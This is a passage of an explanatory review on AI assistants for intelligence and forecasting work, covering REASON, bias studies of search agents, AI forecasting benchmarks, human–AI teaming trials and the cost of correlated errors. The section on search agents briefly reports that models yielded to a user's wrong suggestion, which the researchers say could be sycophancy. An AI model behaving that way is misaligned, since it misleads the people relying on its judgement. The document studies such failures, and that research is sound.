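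Recalibration can also repair some distortions that AI tools introduce. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) studied AI agents that pass probabilities to one another. Accuracy fell over successive rounds when agents misstated their confidence and drifted towards the previous agent's answer. Correcting for both faults recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but a tool can learn such a correction only from questions with known answers.

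## What do AI tools for analysts do, and how well do the models themselves weigh evidence?

AI tools can do part of the work that structured techniques leave to the analyst. If a tool lists the hypotheses or rates the evidence, the result depends on how well the language model inside it reasons. Language models may have the same faults that Heuer and others designed the techniques to counter in people.

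### Six kinds of help

Most tools start with search. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise large amounts of public information and lets analysts ask questions through a chatbot. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes the platform and reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts. Finding evidence that an analyst has missed is harder than summarising, because the tool has to look for evidence against what the analyst already believes.

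Other tools criticise a draft, an idea older than today's language models. Cogent, an assistant for intelligence analysts described in *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (2019), could detect when a user had looked only for supporting evidence, had settled for the first hypothesis that seemed good enough, or had not considered how complete the evidence was.

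A third kind of tool generates hypotheses, the step of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that the experiments on people barely tested. A fourth fills in the ACH matrix. *GroundWork* demonstrates one such tool on two opposing judgements about the supply of rare-earth magnets, using five public reports. Most of the evidence the tool found did not help decide between them. The reports described a shortage that both sides accepted, and possible remedies, but not whether anyone could build enough new capacity within five years. Heuer hoped analysts would discover this kind of thing by reading along the matrix's rows. The evaluation used worked scenarios and expert feedback, so nobody knows yet whether the tool makes judgements more accurate.

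The magnet example also seems to contain a crux, a question whose answer would change what the parties to a disagreement believe. The question is whether new factories can open in time. A tool that reads only the two sides' arguments can easily pick a question that seems important but whose answer would change nobody's mind. To avoid this, it would have to ask each expert what they would believe if the answer were yes and if it were no.

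The last kind of tool produces forecasts. *AIA Forecaster*, for example, does this by combining the answers of several AI agents. These tools are the easiest to test because anyone can compare their probabilities with what happens.

### REASON, a grammar checker for arguments

In early 2023, IARPA, the agency that ran the forecasting tournament, invited research teams to build a tool that would find missing evidence and criticise drafts, under a programme called REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online). Its manager, Steven Rieber, had spent years introducing analysts to structured techniques. He said in a January 2023 interview with DefenseScoop, *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, that these techniques took more time and effort than analysts could spare. With REASON, an analyst would write a draft as usual, press a button and receive comments at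 once.

The programme's web page, IARPA's *REASON*, compares this to an automated grammar checker. Rieber thought the problem was harder than checking grammar, because no formal rules govern evidence and logic in real arguments about complex issues. The call for proposals, whose text HSToday published, set three tasks:

- Find relevant evidence for and against the draft's judgements that the draft does not already use.
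- Identify strengths and weaknesses in its reasoning.
- Turn these findings into comments that help the analyst improve the report.

The software might generate some comments by applying structured techniques automatically. In Rieber's example, it flags an overlooked report that contradicts the draft, and the analyst becomes less confident in the judgement.

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) justifies the programme with the case of "Curveball", an informant who invented most of what US intelligence believed about mobile biological weapons facilities in Iraq. According to the official commission that IARPA cites, people discounted or ignored contrary evidence and did not tell policymakers about signs of the fabrication. The case supports the programme only in part, because a search tool helps analysts who have not seen the contrary evidence, but those who have already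 dismissed it can dismiss the software's comment too.

IARPA planned for an independent team to test the systems, which is more than the agencies did before adopting structured techniques. But the tests mainly covered qualities that readers can see in a report, rather than accuracy. On its web page, IARPA promises reports with the "highest accuracy", yet it lists the aims of testing as showing that REASON helps analysts find valuable evidence, spot strengths and weaknesses in reasoning, and write better reports. The call for proposals defines success as better argumentation and contrasts this with earlier research on accurate forecasts. REASON could therefore pass its tests and still, like ACH in its trial, help analysts understand the evidence better without making them more accurate.

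No results from REASON appear to be public, and IARPA's page does not list the teams it chose. The timetable partly explains this. Proposals were due on 8 May 2023 and the two phases were to last 24 and 18 months, so the programme would have finished in November 2026 at the earliest. On that plan, however, the first phase should have ended well before then. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the tools worked or whether they fell behind general-purpose models released in the meantime.

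IARPA's newer plans give AI a larger role. Rieber said in 2023 that REASON would not write reports, and that software capable of writing good ones was "still a long way off". ExecutiveGov's *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* describes COSMIC, a programme that aims to build an AI system that answers intelligence questions itself, using satellite data and other information about places.

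### Who checks the critic?

A tool that criticises drafts must detect bad reasoning even when the prose is fluent. *DREAM* (2026) tested whether automated graders can do this by planting flaws such as circular arguments and unsupported claims in versions of long research reports, while keeping the writing fluent. An existing grader scored the flawed versions only about 9% lower on average, and often rated them above the sound ones. DREAM's own grader, which examines the reasoning directly, scored them about 40% lower. Its developers also designed the test, which may exaggerate the gap. Even so, a general instruction to assess quality is evidently a poor way to find faulty arguments.

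This is a small case of a problem that worries Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of rapid AI progress. Its *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that, as AI does more of the research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will soon be able to quickly build a strong tool for working out what is true. It will be harder to know whether the tool leads people towards the truth.

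Forethought says AI became good at programming partly because code is easy to check. Forecasting has a similar advantage, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether an explanation of a difficult concept clarifies it or merely feels satisfying. A developer who trains a tool to give answers that people find helpful may therefore get one that is good at persuading them. The same difficulty affects very long-range forecasts, as Forethought's footnotes add, and many contested risks, because the right answer exists but nobody can look it up.

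Its other main worry is that people will come to trust a mediocre tool simply because it arrived first, and that the tool will then recommend itself. Forethought's proposals include:

- Make tools open to inspection, so that a record of what they did can help settle disputes about which to trust.
- Start collecting data that future tools will need, such as recordings of researchers' discussions.
- Train models only on text from before a certain date, so that developers can test their forecasts on later events.
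- Have organisations with good incentives but little money publish evaluations of other people's tools.

These are sensible, though an inspectable record can show which documents a tool read but not whether it weighed them correctly. Forethought also suggests deploying early versions where adoption is the main obstacle, even if they are "not yet very good". It accepts that this might entrench bad tools, but argues that some tool will have a first-mover advantage anyway. ACH became standard before anyone had tested it properly, which is a reason for caution about deploying tools early.

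Intelligence officers have also debated this in the CIA's journal. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), from the December issue, acknowledges current limitations but argues that the early signs justify concrete research and development. Studies in Intelligence (2026) gave AI its own section in June, and Edmondson's warning about platforms that reward speed followed in September. Edmondson adds that these pressures "rarely manifest as immediate error", and wants analysts to choose explicitly how they approach a judgement. If Edmondson is right, an agency could introduce a tool, see no increase in mistakes, and still be losing the habits that prevent later ones. These are essays rather than experiments. The two positions are compatible, since a research programme could look for the slow damage that Edmondson describes.

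### How agents search for evidence

An AI agent is a language model that can take a series of actions, such as running searches and opening documents. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models as agents in 1,000 small fictional worlds. Each world had 19 to 29 short documents and a question with a known answer, such as who directed an invented symposium. Because the names were new, the models could not rely on memory.

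One experiment tested for anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer seen. The first page of search results always contained one document supporting the right name, one supporting a wrong name and one irrelevant document. The researchers changed only which of the two names came first. In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong name in the question, saying they believed it was the answer but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

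| Model | Extra wrong answers when the wrong name came first (percentage points) | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | none detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | none detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | none detected |
| Claude Fable 5 | unclear | unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 42.0 |
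| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21.5 |

Nine of the ten models showed anchoring, and the tenth, Fable 5, had too many missing responses to tell. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence at once, its order detectably affected only Qwen3-Next, so the bias seems to come largely from how agents search. In the anchoring test, agents could make only three searches or document openings, and some stopped too early. When Opus 5 saw the wrong name first, it chose that name in none of the 58 trials where it also opened the document with the right one, and in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't. More reading would probably help Opus 5 but not MiniMax M2.5, which chose the wrong name in 66% of the trials where it opened the right document.

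The wrong suggestion hurt six of the nine models with usable results, in different ways. The two GPT-5.6 models ran searches that turned up much less evidence against the suggestion. Qwen3-Next usually found such evidence but opened it less often. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 mostly opened it and still gave more wrong answers. Xiao and Yu note that this could be confirmation bias, trust in the user, or sycophancy. The cause may matter less to analysts than the effect, because they usually start with a view and may mention it when they ask for help.

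Telling the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis improved the accuracy of four models, including Qwen3-Next by 23 points and GLM-5 by 30. But MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate, even though it opened opposing evidence more often. A developer who checks only whether a tool consults both sides would miss that drop in accuracy.

In a third experiment, agents received a record of ten earlier steps that had led nowhere. Eight of the nine models tested were then less likely to switch to a productive line of search than after an equally long record of neutral steps. The effect was largest for Qwen3-Next, which switched 87% of the time after the neutral record and 23.5% after the dead-end record. It made no detectable difference whether the record described the work as the agent's own or somebody else's, so the effect doesn't seem to come from feeling responsible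 for a failing plan, which is often why people persist with one.

The documents were typically under 20 words long, and the agents did not have to judge whether a source was lying. Real intelligence work is harder in both respects, although an agent doing it would usually have more than three steps.

### Testing a hypothesis

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will often try 8-10-12, hear that it fits, and grow more confident. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, so trying 1-2-3, which should fail if the guess is right, would have exposed the mistake.

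In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar game with various rules and up to 45 turns. They tested eleven set-ups, from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025. Each proposed more sets that fitted its current guess than contradicted it. The set-ups discovered between 6% and 73% of the rules, and those that tried more contradicting sets tended to discover more.

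The researchers then tried two remedies that psychologists developed for people. In the first, they told the model to take a property of its last set and try the opposite. In the second, they asked it to find two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't. In the six set-ups where the model reasons at length before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 55% with the first remedy and 57% with the second. In the five where it answers immediately, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the first but fell to 13% with the second. A small model retrained on examples of the first remedy also became better at correcting its own mistakes in mathematics.

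Seeking contradictions is only part of the explanation, though. Letting the Qwen3-32B model reason before answering raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though it then tried contradicting sets much less often. The game also favours looking for contradictions, because most of its rules are broad. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a set that fits the guess can refute it.

An agent can also find the decisive evidence and fail to use it. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, built 60 simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault. Seven models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, experimented on them by raising, lowering or blocking genes, then had to name the fault before proposing a treatment. In one set of 20 organisms, Opus 4.6 restored all 20 to health but diagnosed only 55% correctly. Changing a gene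 further down the chain can compensate for a fault without revealing where it is.

In 43 of the 60 organisms, another fault could explain the initial symptoms but the available experiments could rule it out. The agents ran at least one experiment that separated the true fault from a rival in 91% of their sessions on these organisms. Their diagnosis was right in only 30% of those sessions. In one case, three early experiments counted against a gene called G008, but the agent ran 14 more experiments and then blamed that gene.

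To find out where the reasoning failed, the researchers gave the models finished experiment records and varied the help that came with them:

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and what each fault predicted | 97–100% |
| The full record, two possible faults, and what each fault predicted | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible faults, without the predictions | 51–74% |

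Without the predictions, some models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two faults. They could find the decisive result in a long record and understand it, but they had trouble predicting what results each fault would produce.

Analysts face the same task in every cell of an ACH matrix. The result suggests dividing the work so that experts state what each hypothesis predicts and the model searches the evidence for results that distinguish between the hypotheses. Experts may also find these predictions hard to make, but their colleagues could at least see and dispute them.

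When two faults predicted nearly the same result, the models also correctly answered that the experiment could not separate them only 30–53% of the time. Otherwise, they mostly picked whichever prediction was slightly closer. In a matrix, this error would make useless evidence look diagnostic.

Agents that tested the true cause by pushing it both up and down were right 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that pushed it in only one direction. This may be because the contrast made the cause clearer, or because agents that already suspected the right gene tested it more thoroughly. The organisms were artificial, and Gogleva and colleagues do not claim that models fail as often in real biology.

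### Giving the techniques to the models

If models have some of the same faults as people, structured techniques might help them. *Before the Action* tested this with 988 cases based on scientific papers, company reports and investigations of accidents and computer failures. The cases left out the original conclusions, and 15 models had to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Each model worked once without help and once with a library of 12 structured techniques to choose from. An AI judge then compared the proposals in pairs.

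Nine models received higher overall ratings with the techniques and six received lower ones. A model's performance without the techniques barely predicted whether they would help it. Kimi K2.5, a weak performer, gained the most, with its share of comparisons won rising from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, fell from 72% to 57%. These two results resemble Karvetski and Mandel's suggestion that ACH may harm the best analysts and help the weakest, but the pattern does not hold across the other models.

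The type of problem mattered more. In investigations of transport and industrial accidents, 12 of the 15 models improved with the techniques, while in biomedical science 13 of the 15 got worse. The accident cases required a set of possible explanations and the biomedical cases a single hypothesis, so techniques designed to widen the range of possibilities may have suited the accident cases better. The decline in biomedicine is less certain because the AI judge's assessments matched those of human experts less closely there than in other fields.

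These ratings measure how well grounded, insightful and useful the hypotheses seemed, not whether they were true, so a model could win with four plausible causes of a crash even if it omitted the real one.

The records of the models' work show that some models listed several good explanations while working through the steps but left most of them out of the final answer, which may be one reason the techniques sometimes backfired. An analyst who saw only the final answer would not know that the model had considered the others, so a tool of this kind should show the full list.

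## Do people judge more accurately with an AI assistant?

Testing an AI model alone can't settle whether it improves people's judgement, because that also depends on how well they weigh evidence without it and whether they take its advice into account. Trials with people are often outdated because models improve faster than researchers can publish, and several of the best trials used systems that are now badly out of date.

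### A good adviser and a bad one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six numbers, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023. The participants answered in late November, about five weeks before the correct answers emerged. Everyone had a chatbot open and had to consult it at least once, but the researchers randomly assigned people to different ones:

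- The good adviser was GPT-4-Turbo, then among the strongest models, with instructions to forecast like a superforecaster by starting from base rates and giving a range.
- The bad adviser was the same model with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident.
- The control group got a much weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all.

To make the questions comparable, the researchers trimmed the most extreme errors and divided the rest by the spread of errors in the control group. The table shows the average of these scaled errors, so lower is better.

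| | Control group | Good adviser | Bad adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of US transport shares | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Refugees and migrants | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's computing power | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles to the dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| All six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| All except Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

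Across all six questions, people with the good adviser had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the bad adviser had 28% less. The difference between the two advisers could easily be due to chance.

The Bitcoin question distorts this result. It asked for the network's "hash rate", the number of calculations its computers perform each second, and many people seem to have confused this with the price of a bitcoin. The right answer was enormous, and the bad, overconfident adviser happened to push people in the right direction. The median forecast in its group was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups. Without this question, the good adviser reduced error by 41% and the bad one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. This finding is more plausible, but the researchers chose to drop the question after seeing the results, so someone should repeat the trial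 before anyone relies on it.

The bad adviser's success is still odd, because when the researchers put the questions to both advisers directly, the bad one was further from the truth every time and overestimated the number of refugees nearly sixfold. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with any strong model makes people think harder.

A duller explanation is that many participants had no idea of the right scale. Someone who doesn't know whether thousands or millions of aircraft fly on a given day gains a lot from an adviser whose own forecast is 46% too high, as the bad adviser's was. The rouble was the only question on which its users did worse than the control group, perhaps because people can easily find out roughly what a currency is worth. If this explanation is right, the trial says little about experts, who seldom need rescuing from an error of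 that size in their own field. (Very small probabilities may be an exception, since experts can differ about those by a factor of a hundred.)

The trial also had no group without a chatbot, because the researchers wanted everyone to engage equally with the task. That is reasonable, but it means they can't say whether people forecast better with an assistant than with none. They acknowledge that using an assistant could have been worse than having none, though they think this unlikely. The control group's model was also both weaker and forbidden to forecast, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

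Many earlier studies of office work found that AI helps the least skilled people most. Schoenegger and colleagues expected the same in forecasting but found no sign of it. They measured skill with a few quick questions, so they could have missed a difference.

### How accurate AI forecasters are now

GPT-4 was a poor forecaster by itself. In a 2023 tournament, it did not significantly outperform a strategy that used no information. The best AI systems of late 2026 forecast about as well as the best people, at least on the kinds of questions used in forecasting contests.

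The clearest evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
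| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is small compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). People still did better individually, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, though they had taken nine of the top ten the previous season. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so parity applies to the best systems, not to any system an analyst might use.

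ForecastBench, which continuously compares AI systems with superforecasters, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, where a machine's ability to process large amounts of data is an obvious advantage. The other half come from prediction markets and similar sites, and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first with publicly named developers to rank above the superforecasters on those questions too.

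Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores all date from one round in 2024. The institute had listed this among its caveats and planned a new round for autumn 2026. The objection applies less to the Metaculus result, because its professionals competed in the same season as the bots.

ForecastBench shows its contestants the market's price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measures how much this helps, on a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50% to everything earns 50. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have earned 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system (76.6) and the superforecasters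 (75.6) came closest to doing so. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so their comparison with Cassi's system is fair, but both started from an estimate that many other people had already refined. An expert judging a contested risk may have no such estimate.

Contest questions also differ from the ones policymakers tend to ask about a risk, which are often conditional because officials want to know what would happen if they acted. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a blogger's account of conversations with researchers at the institute, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. The researchers think the systems have improved but still trail the top superforecasters on these questions.

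Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. That miss alone proves little, but repeated underestimates suggest a bias.

### Does a person still add anything?

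When Schoenegger and colleagues ran their trial, a good human forecaster was better than the model. Now that the best systems match the best people, an expert who consults one may improve and still do worse than the system alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60% of cases correctly, an AI system diagnoses 80%, and the doctor using the system reaches 72%. The doctor has improved by 12 percentage points, but the hospital would get more diagnoses right by using the system's answers.

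The largest review of this question, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), covered 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises the review as finding that people working with AI did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy when people were making decisions but did better at creating content. It usually did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

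Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots, and the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect. A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development has since reanalysed the evidence and judged the earlier verdict too pessimistic. The institute's October 2026 announcement, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, attributes part of the problem to neglect of how people learn. That is plausible, since someone who has used a tool for an hour can hardly know when to trust it. But people need feedback to learn this, and they seldom get it on contested risks.

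Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how involving a person can reduce accuracy. They gave 192 online participants four two-choice questions each, on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was correct on exactly three of each person's four.

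People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. The model's initial answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better to copy them. The reported figures make it possible to work out roughly where they lost ground:

Questions where the model was wrong: 192, of which people answered 72 correctly

Correct answers overall: 71% of 768 = about 545

Correct answers where the model was right: 545 − 72 = 473 out of 576

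People therefore corrected 72 of the model's mistakes (38%) but went wrong on about 103 of the questions it had answered correctly (18%). They ended up with fewer correct answers than the model alone because its right answers were three times as common as its mistakes.

As models improve, people have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly reject. If people kept the same habits with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would be right about 80% of the time. In practice they would probably learn to trust the model more, but then they would catch fewer of its remaining errors.

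The 72 corrections somewhat overstate the participants' skill. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants showed more skill, for example by drawing out a contradiction or piecing the answer together from several replies. People can sometimes correct a model's errors, but here they didn't do so often enough to make up for the good answers they rejected.

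To counter confirmation bias, half the participants also read the model's best argument for each of the two answers before the conversation. This made them more sceptical of the model's answer. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave it by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others, and they were more accurate when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the rest, but that difference could be chance, and their final probabilities had worse Brier scores. Reading both arguments seems to have protected them somewhat against the model's errors, but also made them somewhat more doubtful of its correct answers.

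A second experiment by the same team had more discouraging results. Participants read long answers from a GPT-4 model and researched the claims online. Their confidence in the answers rose even when the answers were wrong.

An earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people and a model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that much of the benefit came from people giving their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the model when they didn't. This works as long as people know things that the model doesn't, which becomes rarer as models learn more.

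On this account, a human expert's value depends heavily on private knowledge. An intelligence analyst with secret reports that the assistant can't read has something to add, but an expert whose opinion rests on published papers may have much less, because the assistant has probably read them too.

An assistant can make an expert's judgement worse if the expert doesn't notice that they are both drawing on the same information. For example, an analyst who hears an assistant repeat the conclusion of a report that both have read may take this as independent support and count the report twice. Dingwen Kong and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology call this mistake "correlation neglect" and built a mathematical model of it, which WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* described in November 2026.

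In the MIT team's model, when a user and an assistant share a lot of information and the user doesn't notice the overlap, the pair does worse than either would alone. A more capable assistant lowers accuracy further, because the user finds its agreement more convincing. Distrusting the assistant slightly more than it deserves can help, because this offsets some of the user's double counting of shared information. These results follow from assumptions about how people behave, so they show how a good assistant could lower accuracy but not how often it does.

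Schoenegger and colleagues draw a comparison with chess, where, by their account, people were much stronger than computers until about 1994, could make the difference to a human–computer team for the next ten years, and had little to offer after that. Forecasting may be going the same way. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues instead for superforecasters working with AI, though the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The contests can't settle the disagreement because they rank people against machines and don't test whether a superforecaster improves on the AI's forecast.

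### Consultants and financial analysts

Most of these participants were members of the public answering questions outside their own field. Professionals know their subject and have reputations to protect, so they may use an assistant more carefully.

In a field experiment published in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, such as proposing and marketing a new product, consultants with AI worked about 25% faster and produced clearly better work. The researchers also designed a business problem that the model tended to get wrong. On that problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. A current model might solve that problem easily, but it is still relevant that skilled people working in their own profession could not reliably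 tell which kind of task they were facing.

Financial analysts are a closer match for intelligence analysts. They read large amounts of conflicting material, write reports and make forecasts, and they find out within months how accurate those forecasts were. In December 2023 FactSet, a company that sells financial data, added an AI tool called Mercury to its platform at no extra charge. Analysts could ask it questions in plain language and have it draw charts from FactSet's data.

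Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, used the launch as a natural experiment. They collected reports by 413 teams of analysts on 2,443 US companies from January 2022 to October 2024. They then compared how reports that cited FactSet as a source changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period. Anything that affected all analysts, such as an unpredictable economy or the general spread of ChatGPT, should show up in both groups and cancel out. Their statistical model also allows for lasting differences between analysts and for anything that made a particular company harder to forecast in a particular year.

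After the launch, reports that cited FactSet became richer relative to the others, with 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more analytical methods. They were also more likely to come out within three days of a company's results. A supervisor who judged the reports by reading them would have thought they were better.

Their earnings forecasts got modestly worse, although FactSet's customers were hoping for an improvement. Xue and colleagues measured each analyst's error against the typical error of everyone who had recently forecast the same company's earnings. On this measure, accuracy fell by 0.157 standard deviations. For a company whose forecast errors typically vary by 10 cents a share, that would be about 1.6 cents of extra error relative to other analysts.

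Xue and colleagues could see who cited FactSet but not who used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the later reports may differ from the earlier ones in ways unrelated to AI. The researchers found no similar changes in reports that cited rival data companies, and the results held when they reweighted the reports to make the two groups more alike. They accept that they can't entirely rule out such differences. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it comes from professionals doing their real jobs over nearly a year.

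Their explanation is overload. Mercury made it cheap to find information, but someone still had to check it, decide what mattered and turn it into one number. Three results support this:

- The loss of accuracy was concentrated among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. Less busy analysts showed little or no loss.
- The FactSet reports contained more conflicting signals after the launch, and reports with more conflict had less accurate forecasts.
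- The researchers trained a computer model to predict earnings from the signals in the reports, the companies' accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts. Its accuracy did not fall for the FactSet reports, so the information in them was apparently as useful as before.

The last result is the most informative because it makes it unlikely that Mercury simply gave analysts bad data. It doesn't prove that analysts were overloaded, because busy analysts may have accepted the tool's output too readily, which would produce much the same pattern. Xue and colleagues looked for such carelessness by testing whether the fastest reports lost the most accuracy, and found no sign that they did. That test could miss some carelessness, since an analyst can publish slowly and still not check the tool's output.

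Bertomeu and colleagues (2025), however, studied a month in which Italy banned ChatGPT, and their results suggest that financial analysts forecast better with it than without it. Xue and colleagues reconcile the two findings by arguing that ChatGPT mostly saved analysts time on routine work, which left more attention for judgement, while Mercury gave them more to read. Analysts themselves seem unsure. In a survey that Xue and colleagues cite, only 9% said AI made their forecasts more accurate, and 55% had concerns about its accuracy or bias.

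If overload is the right explanation, tools such as REASON that look for overlooked evidence could lower accuracy unless they also help the analyst combine that evidence. Xue and colleagues recommend tools that rank and reconcile conflicting signals instead of just returning more of them.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial in which working intelligence analysts used a current AI assistant on questions with known answers. Such a trial would be fairly cheap, since the British trial of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) needed only 50 analysts.

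### When the assistant goes away

An analyst who relies on an assistant may also become worse at judging its advice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomised experiments, with 1,222 participants, that tested how people perform just after losing AI help.

In the first, people worked through 15 problems with fractions. For the first 12, some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given the solutions, so they could get a correct answer just by asking. They then lost access to it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57%, compared with 73% for people who had worked alone throughout. Those who had used AI also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

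This comparison was not quite fair because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a weak participant with AI could pass that test by copying. In the second experiment they tested everyone beforehand without AI, so its result is the better estimate. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which is still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping could be chance. Liu and colleagues report that the pattern also held in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

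A loss of six points after roughly ten minutes of help is striking, but it may not last, because people who have just been helped could be less willing to make an effort for only a few minutes. Nobody was paid for correct answers, and solving fractions is very different from expert judgement. The experiments also don't show whether years of use slowly harm a specialist's work, as Edmondson worries could happen in intelligence.

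How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, the researchers asked them afterwards:

| | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 27% | 76% |
| Did not use the AI | 12% | 89% |
| Control group | – | 77% |

The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, so differences in initial skill probably don't explain the results. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked only for hints may have been more determined from the start.

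Developers could therefore have an assistant ask for the analyst's own estimate and reasons before it gives an answer. That would keep the analyst practising and record what they believed before the assistant influenced them. But it may not do much to prevent deference. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment also had to commit to an answer before they spoke to the model, and the average probability they gave to the model's answer still rose from 53% to 81%.

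## Does a shared AI assistant make a group more accurate or only more alike?

Governments usually combine several experts' answers, but averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the experts take from the same assistant. Whether a shared assistant makes the group more or less accurate depends on how much each member improves and how similar their errors become.

### What correlation costs a group

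Suppose n experts answer many questions, and each expert's errors average zero with variance σ² (the average squared error). The correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. One can split each error into a part that all the experts share, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the private part by n:

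Variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For 50 experts with a correlation of 0.3:

σ²(0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 50) = 0.314σ²

The average of n independent experts has a variance of σ²/n, so the average of these 50 is only as precise as that of 1 ÷ 0.314, or about 3.2, independent experts. Recruiting more hardly helps, because even a thousand could not match more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly.

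An assistant affects both numbers in the formula. Suppose it reduces each expert's typical error (σ) from 20 percentage points to 15, but raises the correlation from 0.1 to 0.5:

Group of 50 without the assistant: √(400 × (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 50)) = 6.9 points

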